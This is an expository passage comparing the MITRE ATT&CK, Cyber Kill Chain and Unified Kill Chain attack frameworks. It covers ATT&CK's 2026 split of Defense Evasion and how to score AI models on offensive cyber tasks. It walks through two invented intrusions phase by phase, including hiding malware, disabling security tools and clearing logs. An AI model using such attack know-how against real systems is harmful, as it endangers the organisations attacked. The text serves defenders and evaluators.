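MITRE has repeatedly changed how it divides adversary goals into tactics, though the goals themselves may not have changed much. Strom and colleagues expected tactics to "remain relatively static over time because adversary goals are unlikely to change". Collection, however, was originally part of Exfiltration. MITRE separated them because gathering data and removing it can happen at different times and give defenders different chances to notice.

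MITRE added the Impact tactic in version 4 of ATT&CK, which its *Version History* dates to 30 April 2019. Impact covers damage to the integrity or availability of systems and data. The earlier tactics mostly described attackers who wanted to steal information. They did not cover ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for payment, or attackers who wipe disks, manipulate financial transactions or flood a service until it stops working. A matrix that MITRE (2019) presented has twelve tactics, from Initial Access to Impact.

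From 2017, MITRE kept a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, of what attackers do before they break in. Version 8 of ATT&CK, released in October 2020, added this material to the Enterprise matrix as two new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, bringing the total to fourteen. A test suite therefore has to test more to cover every ATT&CK tactic than it did before that release. A suite from 2019 could have covered them all without asking a model to research a target.

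MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour. The change did not affect the tactics, but it altered what counts as one technique, so a count of techniques from 2019 is not comparable with a later one.

Version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). When MITRE announced the plan, well before the release, it intended to call the second tactic Impair Defenses, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*.

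Defense Evasion was split because it covered two attacker goals, and a tactic is supposed to represent one. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that under Stealth, the security tools keep running but fail to spot the attacker, who blends in with normal activity. Under Defense Impairment, the attacker disrupts the tools themselves. MITRE describes these techniques as "direct interference with defensive systems".

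The distinction is also useful for testing AI models. Disguising activity requires knowledge of what normal activity looks like, while switching off a monitoring tool requires knowledge of the tool and usually enough permissions to change it.

Stealth is still a mixed category. It now includes the technique Social Engineering, with impersonation and email spoofing as sub-techniques. MITRE's description covers persuading people to reset a password or approve a payment "while minimizing technical indicators". An evaluator who tests whether a model can talk a help desk into resetting a password could therefore file the result under Stealth, where few readers would look for it.

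### What happened to Impair Defenses

Before the split, Defense Evasion contained a technique called Impair Defenses, which covered much of what is now the Defense Impairment tactic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog shows that MITRE revoked Impair Defenses, named Disable or Modify Tools as its replacement, and distributed its sub-techniques as follows.

| Behaviour under Impair Defenses | Place in version 19 |
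|---|---|
| Disabling security tools; blocking the signals they collect | Merged into the technique Disable or Modify Tools |
| Disabling Windows, cloud or Linux audit logs; faking security alerts | Sub-techniques of Disable or Modify Tools |
| Disabling or changing a system firewall | New technique, Disable or Modify System Firewall |
| Disabling or changing a cloud or network-device firewall | Sub-techniques of the new firewall technique |
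| Preventing command history logging; using safe mode; downgrading to a weaker version | Three separate techniques |

Clearing system logs, previously elsewhere in Defense Evasion, also moved under Disable or Modify Tools. That name used to belong to a sub-technique of Impair Defenses and now covers considerably more. A 2025 result for "Disable or Modify Tools" and one from late 2026 may therefore be based on different sets of behaviours.

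Tactic identification numbers cause a similar problem, because Stealth now uses Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, warns that a saved search for TA0005 can return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. The guide also says that a few techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation instead of either new tactic.

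### Ten tasks before and after the split

Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks, all tagged Defense Evasion under ATT&CK version 18. A model solves six of them, so the evaluator reports a success rate of 60%. After version 19 is released, the evaluator divides the same ten tasks between the new tactics without running the model again.

| Tactic | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (version 18) | All ten | 6 of 10 | 60% |
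| Stealth (version 19) | Hide a file; obscure a program's code; disguise a program as a legitimate one; delay activity to outlast an automated check; impersonate a supplier; fake an email's sender | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Defense Impairment (version 19) | Switch off a security tool; clear a system log; change a firewall rule; disable cloud logging | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The new figures are more informative because they show that the model hides fairly well but is poor at disabling defences, at least on these few tasks. Comparing them with the old figure is misleading, however. A chart that tracks TA0005 would show the model improving from 60% to 83% between versions, even though every individual result is the same. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that attackers did not change their behaviour on the release date either.

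Replacing one tactic with two also changes averages. In an overall score that weights each tactic equally, these ten tasks used to contribute one score of 60%. They now contribute two, which average 54% and make up a larger share of the total. The results would also change if a task belonged to both new tactics, as Positive Technologies says some techniques do. If one of the solved Stealth tasks also counted as Defense Impairment, that tactic's rate would rise from 25% to 40%, and the two rows would add up to eleven tasks.

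An evaluator can avoid most of this by recording the ATT&CK version with every score and keeping the result of each task. The evaluator can then sort old and new results into the same version's categories. MITRE helps by preserving earlier releases and numbering the versions of individual techniques. The conversion still requires judgement. For example, anyone following Elastic's instructions for re-tagging an old rule mainly has to decide whether the behaviour evades detection or disables a control.

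Version numbers matter even more because people adopt new releases at different times. Portland State University's course page *Adversary Models* still lists 14 Enterprise tactics. A reader who learned the old scheme could easily take a Stealth score as the successor to a Defense Evasion score, and could not tell from the published 60% and 83% alone that the model had not improved.

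## The Unified Kill Chain and its eighteen phases

The Cyber Kill Chain puts its phases in order but has little detail about what happens inside a network, while ATT&CK has that detail but no set order. Paul Pols set out to combine them in his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks* (2017). Fancy Bear is another name for APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia. Pols's speaker profile for the security conference BSidesLV, *Paul Pols*, lists him as a technical lead in a team of ethical hackers at the security firm Fox-IT, so he also knew attacks from the attacker's side.

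He later presented the model in a white paper, *The Unified Kill Chain*. Version 1.2 (October 2022) divides eighteen phases into three groups: In, Through and Out. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) describes the same groups as establishing a foothold, network propagation and actions on objectives. The table applies the phases to intrusion A (the false invoice) and intrusion B (the stolen password).

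| Group | Phase | What the attacker does | Intrusion A | Intrusion B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 1. Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Finds the employee's address | Finds the remote-access page |
| In | 2. Weaponization | Prepares what the attack needs | Prepares the invoice, the software and a server to control it | Perhaps buys the password |
| In | 3. Delivery | Gets a malicious object to the target | Sends the email | Nothing |
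| In | 4. Social Engineering | Manipulates people into unsafe actions | Gets the employee to open the attachment | Nothing |
| In | 5. Exploitation | Takes advantage of flaws in systems | Nothing | Nothing |
| In | 6. Persistence | Keeps access to a system | Installs the remote-control software | Can log in again with the password |
| In | 7. Defense Evasion | Avoids detection and other defences | Disguises the software as an invoice | Looks like an employee working late |
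| In | 8. Command and Control | Communicates with controlled systems | Sends instructions to the software | Nothing |
| Through | 9. Pivoting | Uses a controlled system to reach others that are not directly accessible | Connects to the file server through the employee's computer | Nothing |
| Through | 10. Discovery | Learns about systems and the network | Finds the file server | Finds the customer records |
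| Through | 11. Privilege Escalation | Gains higher permissions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Through | 12. Execution | Runs code on a system | Runs the software hidden in the attachment | Nothing |
| Through | 13. Credential Access | Obtains passwords or other credentials | Collects passwords from the computer | Nothing |
| Through | 14. Lateral Movement | Gains control of other systems | Logs in to the file server | Nothing |
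| Out | 15. Collection | Gathers data from the network | Gathers the customer records | Opens the customer records |
| Out | 16. Exfiltration | Removes data from the network | Copies the records out | Copies the records out |
| Out | 17. Impact | Manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems or data | Nothing | Nothing |
| Out | 18. Objectives | Achieves the wider purpose of the attack | Sells the records, for example | Sells the records, for example |

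The login, the most important step in intrusion B, has no obvious place in the table. It would fall under Initial Access in ATT&CK, but Pols's model has no such phase. The model has Delivery, Social Engineering and Exploitation instead, and none of them fits an attacker who logs in with a valid password. This gap is odd because Pols designed the model partly to correct the Cyber Kill Chain's focus on malware.

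### What Pols added

Social Engineering has its own phase because Pols wanted to make the role of users explicit. In Lockheed Martin's chain, tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw both count as Exploitation. Separating them makes sense when testing AI, because a model that writes convincing emails may be very bad at finding software flaws, and an average score would not show the difference.

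Pols added Pivoting to account for choke points, the places an attacker must get through to reach the rest of a network. Pivoting means opening a route through a controlled machine. It is easy to confuse with Lateral Movement, which means taking control of a machine at the other end of that route. In intrusion A, one login to the file server involves both. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (Wilkens, Ortmann and colleagues, 2021) turns the model into software and defines Pivoting as traffic from one part of the network to another. Its definition of Lateral Movement also allows such traffic, so the direction of a connection isn't enough to tell the two phases apart.

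The Objectives phase covers the reason for the attack. Copying a politician's emails is Exfiltration, while publishing them to influence an election would be an objective. Defenders can use the distinction to work out what an attacker is likely to want next. It is less useful to someone running a cyber range, where the stolen records are fake, so nobody can sell them.

Pols also wanted the model to cover damage to data and systems, as well as theft. The name of the phase for this damage has changed. Wilkens and colleagues, working from the model in 2021, call it Target Manipulation, a name Malone had used for one of his extra chains. *Threat Intelligence & The Cyber Kill Chain* (2023), a guide from the security company Flare, calls it Impact, like the ATT&CK tactic.

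The second phase also has two names. Version 1.2 of the white paper calls it Weaponization, while Flare calls it Resource Development. Lockheed Martin used "weaponization" for coupling a trojan with an exploit, but Pols uses it for preparations more generally, including the infrastructure for an attack. His usage is close to ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic, which MITRE defines as creating, buying, compromising or stealing resources such as infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. MITRE's tactic explicitly includes buying access to a network, so a purchased password clearly belongs under Resource Development but fits less well under the name Weaponization.

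An evaluator who reports a "weaponization" score therefore needs to name the framework. Under Lockheed Martin's definition, the task might be to package an exploit that the evaluator supplies. Under Pols's definition in the Unified Kill Chain, registering a web address for a fake supplier could also count. Scores for Defense Evasion also need a named framework, because MITRE has split its tactic of that name and the Unified Kill Chain may not have done the same.

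### Why each group is a loop

The three groups are loops because an attacker may need to go through any of them more than once. An attacker whose email fails may send another, as the group that targeted Lockheed Martin did in March 2009. Inside the network, the attacker can use each newly controlled machine to find others. An attacker who has copied one set of files may return for more.

The middle loop matters most in a segmented network, which is divided into zones with restricted traffic between them. Suppose a bank has separate zones for office computers, servers and payment systems, and each zone accepts connections only from the one before it. An attacker with a foothold on an office computer cannot reach the payment systems directly. They first have to find a server they can reach, obtain a password or higher permissions, and take control of it. From that server, they have to repeat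 much of this process on machines that were previously out of reach.

A results table with one row per phase would hide the repetition. An evaluator could truthfully mark Discovery as achieved if a model explored the office zone but then failed to find its way around the server zone. The repetition also makes the whole attack harder, since a model has to succeed on every pass. But the passes often aren't independent. An administrator's password found in the first zone may open all the others, and the later passes then test very little.

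Mandiant described this part of an attack as a cycle before Pols did. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how attackers direct malware, summarises Mandiant's model, in which an attacker with a foothold repeatedly escalates privileges, explores the network, moves laterally and maintains a presence. Mandiant treated these steps as optional and ordered them differently from Pols, who places Discovery before Privilege Escalation and puts Persistence in the first group.

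Wilkens and colleagues formalised Pols's phases as a state machine, a diagram of the situations an attacker can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. They also changed the groups again. They put Reconnaissance and Weaponization in a separate group, because defenders can rarely see either, and moved Lateral Movement out of the group for entering new zones. Breaking into a new zone is optional in their diagram. An attacker who already knows the network well can move between machines without exploring it, and one who has reached the goal can go back and start on something else.

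The diagram still restricts the order of some phases. For example, an attacker has to collect data before exfiltrating it. Wilkens and colleagues also say that malware delivery must come before command and control or lateral movement, but that is true only of attacks that use malware. If the attacker in intrusion B used the stolen password to log in to a second server, that would be lateral movement without delivery.

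To test the diagram, they used it to link security alerts that might belong to the same attack. On a public dataset, their software condensed 446,458 alerts into 700 possible attacks. They then added a realistic ten-day attack to the data. The software produced 686 candidates, about 69 a day, which included large parts of that attack. This suggests that a model with skippable and repeatable phases can still be specific enough to be useful, although an analyst would have to read through many false alarms.

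### Four cases and a comparison of models

Pols began by comparing existing models. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* cites his work for the many variants in the literature, some with different types of stage. Pols then examined three attacks by Fox-IT's red team, security professionals who attack organisations at their request. He also modelled the attacks of APT28 and conducted interviews.

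Red teams are a convenient source for this kind of research because they can report what they did, including steps that the defenders never noticed. An outsider has to reconstruct APT28's attacks from traces, which can be incomplete. Wilkens and colleagues estimate that only about half of the phases in their diagram might be observable in network traffic. Others, including Exploitation, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, happen on individual machines. A phase missing from a report on APT28 may therefore have happened without leaving evidence, whereas a red team would know whether it had skipped that phase.

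However, red teams, unlike criminals or spies, work to a client's rules and deadline, and the client may give them a starting position inside the network to save time. Such a test doesn't show that an attacker can skip the earlier phases, because the client has supplied the access those phases are meant to gain. The three attacks also came from a single firm, Pols's own employer, so they may reflect the habits of one group of colleagues.

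### Do attackers have to complete every phase?

Pols found that attackers skipped, repeated and reordered phases, and that the order differed between cases. He concludes in *The Unified Kill Chain* that his case studies "falsify a crucial assumption underlying traditional kill chain models", namely that attackers must get through each phase of a fixed sequence. Lockheed Martin's claim that one mitigation breaks the chain depends on that assumption.

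The invented intrusions show how much the order can vary. With the phases numbered as in the table, intrusion A runs roughly 1, 2, 7, 3, 4, 12, 6, 8, 13, 10, 9, 14, 15, 16, 18. The attacker disguises the software before sending it, and the software has to run before it can maintain the attacker's access. Execution therefore happens during entry, although the model lists it in the middle group. Intrusion B is much shorter, at 1, 2, 7, 10, 15, 16, 18. It also includes Persistence, because the attacker can use the password again.

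*Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025), which uses Pols's three groups to study attacks on space systems, notes that some campaigns also lack an entire group. For example, an attacker who breaks into an exposed database and copies its contents doesn't need to move through the network.

One real exception is enough to refute a claim about what attackers "must" do, so Pols needed very few cases. Someone could still defend the claim by defining the phases more broadly. The Senate committee's analysis of the Target breach did something like this when it discussed a login with stolen credentials under Delivery. But if any way of getting in counts as delivery, "every attacker must complete the delivery phase" only means that every attacker gets in somehow, which doesn't help a defender decide what to block.

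According to SecurityWeek, Eric Hutchins, the 2011 paper's lead author, later moved to Meta and wrote a new kill chain with his colleague Ben Nimmo. BlackBerry's *What Is Meta's Cyber Kill Chain?* describes it as modular, with steps whose order may vary. Hutchins has not necessarily rejected the original model, because Meta's also has to cover influence operations, which work quite differently from intrusions.

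Pols's cases are much weaker evidence about what attackers usually do. The six phases of the middle group alone can occur in 720 orders, even if the attacker completes each exactly once. Four cases are too few to show which of these orders are common, or that any phase is nearly universal. A phase that occurred in only half of all intrusions would still appear in all four cases of a random sample about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Pols's cases were not a random sample. The numbers from 1 to 18 are best read as a sensible order for a diagram.

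Pols advises defenders to concentrate on phases that occur often or that are vital to an attacker's path, instead of trying to stop every attack as early as possible. The advice is reasonable, but four cases are far too few to show which phases are frequent. Defenders can work out which phases are vital by studying their own networks.

### Blocking a step the attacker needs

A weaker version of Lockheed Martin's claim still holds despite Pols's finding. Blocking a step that an attacker relies on will disrupt that attack, whether or not other attackers need the same step. For example, requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins would probably stop intrusion B, though it would not affect the email in A.

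Rick Howard, a security writer, defends this approach in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* (Howard, 2026). He says that mature hacking groups use between 20 and 60 techniques in a campaign, and that a defender needs to prevent only one. If the group gets past the defence at step 29, the defences against steps 30 to 60 may still stop it. Pols holds a similar view and also recommends several layers of defence. The two differ mainly in how much they expect from blocking a single step.

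Howard assumes that attackers reuse a successful plan against many victims until someone forces them to change it. He estimates that only 1,000 to 1,500 campaigns are under way at any time, few enough for defenders to prepare for all of them. This rough estimate would require each of the about 490 known groups he counts to run two or three campaigns, and it favors his argument by leaving out unidentified groups. If attackers can use AI to work out a new route for each victim, preparing for routes used in earlier attacks will also be less useful.

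Until recently, Howard considered the approach a failed strategy for most organisations, because only large ones could afford the staff. ATT&CK's techniques are usually too general to turn into firewall rules, so defenders need to know the exact procedures attackers use. He is now more hopeful because Tidal Cyber, a company he advises, used a language model to extract some 20,000 examples of procedures from public reports. Turning these into defences without interrupting a company's normal business is still a separate job, which he hopes AI will make easier.

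The same reasoning applies when an AI model is the attacker. Suppose a model fails every test of Exploitation but does well at Discovery and Collection. Because attackers can skip phases, its failure is reassuring only about intrusions that depend on exploiting a software flaw. Given a working password, the model might still be able to carry out intrusion B.

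## Which phases each framework merges, splits or leaves out

The three frameworks share many names, but the same name does not always cover the same work. The table starts from the Unified Kill Chain, which has the most categories, and gives the closest match in the Cyber Kill Chain and in version 20 of ATT&CK, the current release. The last row covers logging in with a valid password, which only ATT&CK has a category for.

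| Unified Kill Chain | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Close, but ATT&CK's definition does not mention choosing targets |
| 2. Weaponization | Weaponization | Resource Development | Lockheed Martin's phase is much narrower |
| 3. Delivery | Delivery | Initial Access | Initial Access is broader |
| 4. Social Engineering | Exploitation | Initial Access | ATT&CK spreads it over several tactics |
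| 5. Exploitation | Exploitation | Initial Access | ATT&CK spreads it over several tactics |
| 6. Persistence | Installation | Persistence | Installation requires a trojan or backdoor |
| 7. Defense Evasion | None | Stealth and Defense Impairment | Only ATT&CK separates hiding from disabling defences |
| 8. Command and Control | Command and Control | Command and Control | Close |
| 9. Pivoting | Actions on Objectives | None | A few ATT&CK techniques come near it |
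| 10. Discovery | Actions on Objectives | Discovery | Lockheed Martin does not name it |
| 11. Privilege Escalation | Actions on Objectives | Privilege Escalation | Lockheed Martin does not name it |
| 12. Execution | Exploitation | Execution | Exploitation covers only the first time the code runs |
| 13. Credential Access | Actions on Objectives | Credential Access | Lockheed Martin does not name it |
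| 14. Lateral Movement | Actions on Objectives | Lateral Movement | Close, as part of a larger phase |
| 15. Collection | Actions on Objectives | Collection | Close, as part of a larger phase |
| 16. Exfiltration | Actions on Objectives | Exfiltration | Close, as part of a larger phase |
| 17. Impact | Actions on Objectives | Impact | Close, as part of a larger phase |
| 18. Objectives | Actions on Objectives | None | Impact covers some of it |
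| None | None | Initial Access | A login with a valid password |

### How seven and fourteen become eighteen

All eighteen phases of the Unified Kill Chain except Defense Evasion have some counterpart in the Cyber Kill Chain's seven. The Cyber Kill Chain's Reconnaissance, Weaponization, Delivery, Installation, and Command and Control phases each match one Unified Kill Chain phase, Exploitation matches three, and Actions on Objectives matches nine.

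The count could also be ten instead of nine, because running malicious code can fall under two of Lockheed Martin's phases. The first run of a malicious program belongs in Exploitation, the phase that triggers the intruder's code. If the attacker later runs another program on a second machine, that run fits only in Actions on Objectives.

Hutchins and colleagues do not mention exploring the network, gaining higher permissions or stealing passwords when they define that last phase. These three activities fall under it only because it covers everything after the command-and-control channel opens.

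The route from ATT&CK to eighteen is shorter. Take the 14 tactics it had before April 2026, replace Initial Access with Delivery, Social Engineering and Exploitation, and add Pivoting and Objectives:

14 − 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 18

The other 13 tactics each have a matching phase, usually with the same name. ATT&CK now has 15 tactics, so this count treats Stealth and Defense Impairment as one.

The sum compares the finished lists but does not show how Pols arrived at his. MITRE added Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Impact to ATT&CK only after his 2017 thesis. Pols could have taken the first two from Lockheed Martin's chain.

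The Unified Kill Chain and ATT&CK agree best on what happens inside a network. *Mapping honeypots op de Unified Kill Chain / MITRE ATT&CK*, from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a table that sorts ATT&CK techniques for use with honeypots, decoy systems that lure attackers. Each of the table's eight headings, from Discovery to Impact, is both a Unified Kill Chain phase and an ATT&CK tactic. The table leaves out the Unified Kill Chain's Pivoting and Objectives phases.

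### Initial Access is broader than the three phases that replace it

MITRE listed eleven techniques under Initial Access in ATT&CK version 18. Most of them fit one of Pols's three entry phases. Malware on a USB stick is Delivery, persuading an employee by phone to grant access is Social Engineering, and attacking a flaw in a public website is Exploitation.

Four Initial Access techniques do not fit Pols's phases well: Valid Accounts, External Remote Services, Trusted Relationship and Wi-Fi Networks. In each, the attacker can enter through an existing connection that is working as intended. Intrusion B (the stolen password) uses the first two. An evaluator who translated an Initial Access test suite into Pols's phases would therefore have to force tasks that use these techniques into a phase or drop them.

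Translation in the other direction is no easier, because ATT&CK sorts exploits by their purpose. Exploiting a flaw counts as Initial Access if the attacker uses it to enter from outside, Lateral Movement if they use it to take over another internal machine, and Defense Impairment if they use it to weaken a security product. Much the same skill at exploiting software flaws could therefore raise a model's score in all three tactics.

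ATT&CK also splits social engineering across tactics. It puts sending a malicious attachment under Initial Access, the employee opening it under Execution, and a separate Social Engineering technique under Stealth. Pols's single Social Engineering phase is much more convenient for an evaluator measuring how persuasive a model is.

### Pivoting is spread over several tactics

ATT&CK has no tactic for pivoting, although MITRE does describe attackers "pivoting through multiple systems and accounts" in its definition of Lateral Movement.

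The ATT&CK technique closest to pivoting is probably Internal Proxy, in which an attacker relays traffic through a compromised machine. MITRE's *Proxy* describes this as a way to manage command-and-control communications inside a network, reduce the number of outside connections and avoid suspicion. An attacker could have these reasons to relay traffic even to a machine they can already reach, whereas for Pols the purpose of pivoting is to reach machines they otherwise couldn't.

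Another candidate, Network Boundary Bridging, comes closer to that purpose. The attacker takes over a device that separates two parts of a network so that traffic can cross between them. MITRE lists the technique under Defense Impairment.

A model's ability to move from a bank's office zone to its server zone could show up in three ATT&CK tactics or in none of them. To measure it, an evaluator has to add a category or collect the relevant tasks by hand.

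### Hiding, disabling and causing harm

The Unified Kill Chain still uses one phase for both hiding from defences and disabling them, as ATT&CK did with a single tactic before version 19. The Cyber Kill Chain has no phase for either, so an analyst has to record a disguise under the phase where the attacker used it, such as Weaponization for a program that looks like a harmless document.

ATT&CK's new boundary between Stealth and Defense Impairment is slightly blurred. MITRE puts clearing a system log under Defense Impairment, even though the attacker does it to hide evidence. That is reasonable, since defenders depend on logs. But MITRE also puts deleting a cloud machine to remove evidence there, even if the machine had nothing to do with security. An evaluator relying on the tactic names alone would probably look for that technique under Stealth.

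Impact and Objectives are also easy to confuse. Under the definition of Impact given by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers may use these techniques to pursue their end goal or to cover up data theft. Wiping a company's disks is Impact in either case. In Pols's model, the analyst would also have to ask what the attacker wanted, because a wipe that covers up espionage would not itself be the objective. Turner (2021) objects in *Beyond MITRE ATT&CK* that Impact is "clearly not a tactic but rather a result", a criticism that applies at least as well to Objectives.

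### Coding intrusion A

The next two tables label each step of the invented intrusions in each framework. Where several labels fit, the first is the one to use if only one is allowed, and the others follow in brackets. The tables end when the customer records leave the network, so they do not count a later sale under Objectives.

| Step in intrusion A | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
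|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the employee's address | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 2. Prepares the software and a server | Weaponization | Resource Development | Weaponization |
| 3. Disguises the software as an invoice | Weaponization | Stealth | Defense Evasion |
| 4. Sends the email | Delivery | Initial Access | Delivery |
| 5. Gets the employee to open the attachment | Exploitation | Execution | Social Engineering |
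| 6. Runs the software | Exploitation | Execution | Execution |
| 7. Installs it to keep access | Installation | Persistence | Persistence |
| 8. Opens a channel to it | Command and Control | Command and Control | Command and Control |
| 9. Collects passwords | Actions on Objectives | Credential Access | Credential Access |
| 10. Finds the file server | Actions on Objectives | Discovery | Discovery |
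| 11. Logs in to the server through the employee's computer | Actions on Objectives | Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement (Pivoting) |
| 12. Gathers the records | Actions on Objectives | Collection | Collection |
| 13. Copies them out | Actions on Objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

Intrusion A is the kind of attack Lockheed Martin designed the Cyber Kill Chain for. It has steps in all seven phases, but its last five steps fall under a single phase.

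ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain separate those five steps in almost the same way, but they differ more on the steps before the foothold. ATT&CK uses one label for persuading the employee and running the software, while the Unified Kill Chain has a separate label for each.

### Coding intrusion B

| Step in intrusion B | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the remote-access page | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
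| 2. Buys the stolen password | None | Resource Development | Weaponization |
| 3. Logs in | None | Initial Access (Persistence, Stealth) | Defense Evasion (Persistence) |
| 4. Finds the records | Actions on Objectives | Discovery | Discovery |
| 5. Opens them | Actions on Objectives | Collection | Collection |
| 6. Copies them out | Actions on Objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

The second step in the table would need a different label if the attacker had guessed the password or got it free from another criminal, instead of buying it.

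Five of Lockheed Martin's phases are empty, although the attacker leaves with the same records as in intrusion A.

An evaluator who recorded the furthest phase reached would give both intrusions 7 out of 7, while one who counted completed phases would give A 7 and B only 2, making B look like a weak attempt. Neither score describes B well, because it succeeded in fewer steps by needing fewer.

ATT&CK fits intrusion B best because it has an appropriate label for the login and its other labels cover the rest of the intrusion. Its Persistence label fits less well than in intrusion A, however. MITRE notes that this kind of access may end when someone changes the password, whereas software installed on the employee's computer might survive the change.

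The Unified Kill Chain has a label for every step, but the login's label, Defense Evasion, does not show that the attacker got into the network.

Assigning any of these labels also requires knowing what happened. According to Turner, defenders who use automated detection may see a symptom, such as suspicious user behaviour, but not its root cause, which makes the case hard to fit into ATT&CK. The defenders in B might see only a login at an unusual hour. An evaluator is better placed because they have a full record of what the model did, though not necessarily of why.

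### When one step fits several labels

When an event fits several phases, Pols's rule is to label it with only the most specific one. This prevents double counting, so the phase totals add up to the number of events.

The most specific label can be hard to identify. For the login to the file server in intrusion A, Pivoting has the narrower condition, but Lateral Movement better describes the result. The table uses Lateral Movement, but another coder could reasonably choose Pivoting. That choice would move one success from Lateral Movement to Pivoting and leave the total unchanged.

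The rule also doesn't help when a framework lacks the needed category. Under the rule, the login in intrusion B can only count as Defense Evasion or Persistence.

Another rule is to count every label that fits, as Strom and colleagues recommend for ATT&CK techniques. The table shows how many different categories each intrusion covers under the two rules.

| Intrusion and framework | Most specific label only | Every label that fits |
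|---|---|---|
| A, Cyber Kill Chain | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| A, ATT&CK | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| A, Unified Kill Chain | 13 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| B, Cyber Kill Chain | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| B, ATT&CK | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| B, Unified Kill Chain | 6 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The choice matters most for B in ATT&CK, where a single login with a stolen password raises coverage from 40% to 53%. In version 18, MITRE listed Valid Accounts under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. If the password had belonged to an administrator, a coder might also have added Privilege Escalation, bringing B to nine tactics with no further action by the attacker.

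A third option is to split the credit for the login equally among the three tactics. The total would stay at six steps, but Initial Access would count as only a third of a success even though the attacker is fully inside the network.

Categories for avoiding detection are the most sensitive to the counting rule. An older definition of Defense Evasion, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, included techniques from other tactics that had "the added benefit of subverting defenses". In one matrix from before the split, MITRE listed 47 techniques under Defense Evasion, out of 250 entries (a technique with several tactics counts once for each). Almost any quiet step could have Defense Evasion as a second label. Counting only the most specific label would remove many of these second labels, and a model could appear to have become much worse at evasion when only the rule had changed.

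Coders also have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK to Describe Vulnerabilities* uses up to three techniques to describe how an attacker exploits one vulnerability. In its example, a system sends passwords unencrypted, and the attacker listens to the network, obtains a password and uses it to enter an account. Exploiting ten such vulnerabilities could count as ten successes or thirty, even if each action gets only one label.

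The simplest precaution is to store every label that fits each step and mark the main one. Anyone who prefers a different rule can then recalculate the totals without repeating the test.

### Work that fits poorly in all three

Each framework could label everything in A except perhaps the thinking between the steps. Five other kinds of work are harder to classify. None of the three frameworks has a separate category for planning an attack or adapting after a failure. They partly cover discovering new vulnerabilities, judging which targets are valuable and turning stolen access into money, but mostly under categories with other names.

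ATT&CK includes discovering new vulnerabilities in its sub-technique for developing exploits, which falls under the Develop Capabilities technique of the Resource Development tactic. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* notes that attackers may uncover vulnerabilities while writing an exploit. Looking up known vulnerabilities, for example in a database, has its own sub-technique.

That arrangement suits a defender, who rarely sees either activity. It is a serious weakness in a test of AI, because a model that searched a database and a model that found a previously unknown flaw could both be counted as succeeding at Resource Development. In the Unified Kill Chain, both activities would presumably fall under Weaponization. Lockheed Martin's definition of Weaponization begins with an exploit that already exists.

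Valuing targets is easier to find in the frameworks. Hutchins and colleagues include selecting targets in Reconnaissance, and so does Pols. ATT&CK's definition of Reconnaissance mentions only gathering information, but its catalogue includes an example of valuation, in which the criminal group FIN7 compiled a list of victims by filtering companies by revenue. MITRE files this under a technique for gathering information about an organisation.

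Attackers also have to judge what is valuable after they break in. ATT&CK's Collection tactic covers gathering data "of interest to their goal", which assumes that the attacker can tell what is of interest. The group FIN13 spent several months observing a victim's software to understand how legitimate payments worked before attempting fraud. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023) gives this as an example of a technique under Impact, whereas Malone's expanded chain has a phase for this kind of study. An evaluator who gives a model one target and tells it which file to take removes the need for judgement, and a score for Reconnaissance or Collection would not show that.

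MITRE's former PRE-ATT&CK catalogue covered planning in a tactic called Priority Definition Direction. MITRE's page for that tactic now contains only a notice that its content has been merged into the Enterprise catalogue. However, neither of the two tactics that replaced PRE-ATT&CK covers setting priorities or planning itself. Under Reconnaissance, attackers gather information that they can use to plan, and under Resource Development they obtain what the plan requires.

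The kill chains also leave out how an attacker chooses a route from the first phase to the last. Their phases are the steps an attacker carries out, and Pols's Objectives phase covers the purpose of the attack. Two models with identical scores in every category could therefore differ greatly in how well they choose a route.

Adapting after failure is the clearest omission, partly because Lockheed Martin's paper discusses it. Hutchins and colleagues describe persistent attackers as "adjusting their operations based on the success or failure of each attempt". The military kill chain they started from ends with a step for assessing the effect of a strike, but their own chain has no equivalent. Analysts can only see that an attacker has adapted by comparing attempts, as Lockheed Martin did with the three emails of March 2009.

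Pols's loops allow an attacker to try again, but they do not distinguish between repeating a failed step and working out what went wrong. ATT&CK's closest entry may be Fallback Channels, for which MITRE gives the example of a FIN7 backdoor that can switch to a backup channel. The group prepared that switch in advance, so it shows foresight more than adaptation. One model might try the same exploit fifty times, while another might give up after two attempts and look for a password instead. Both failures would be labelled as exploitation, although the models would need quite different improvements to succeed.

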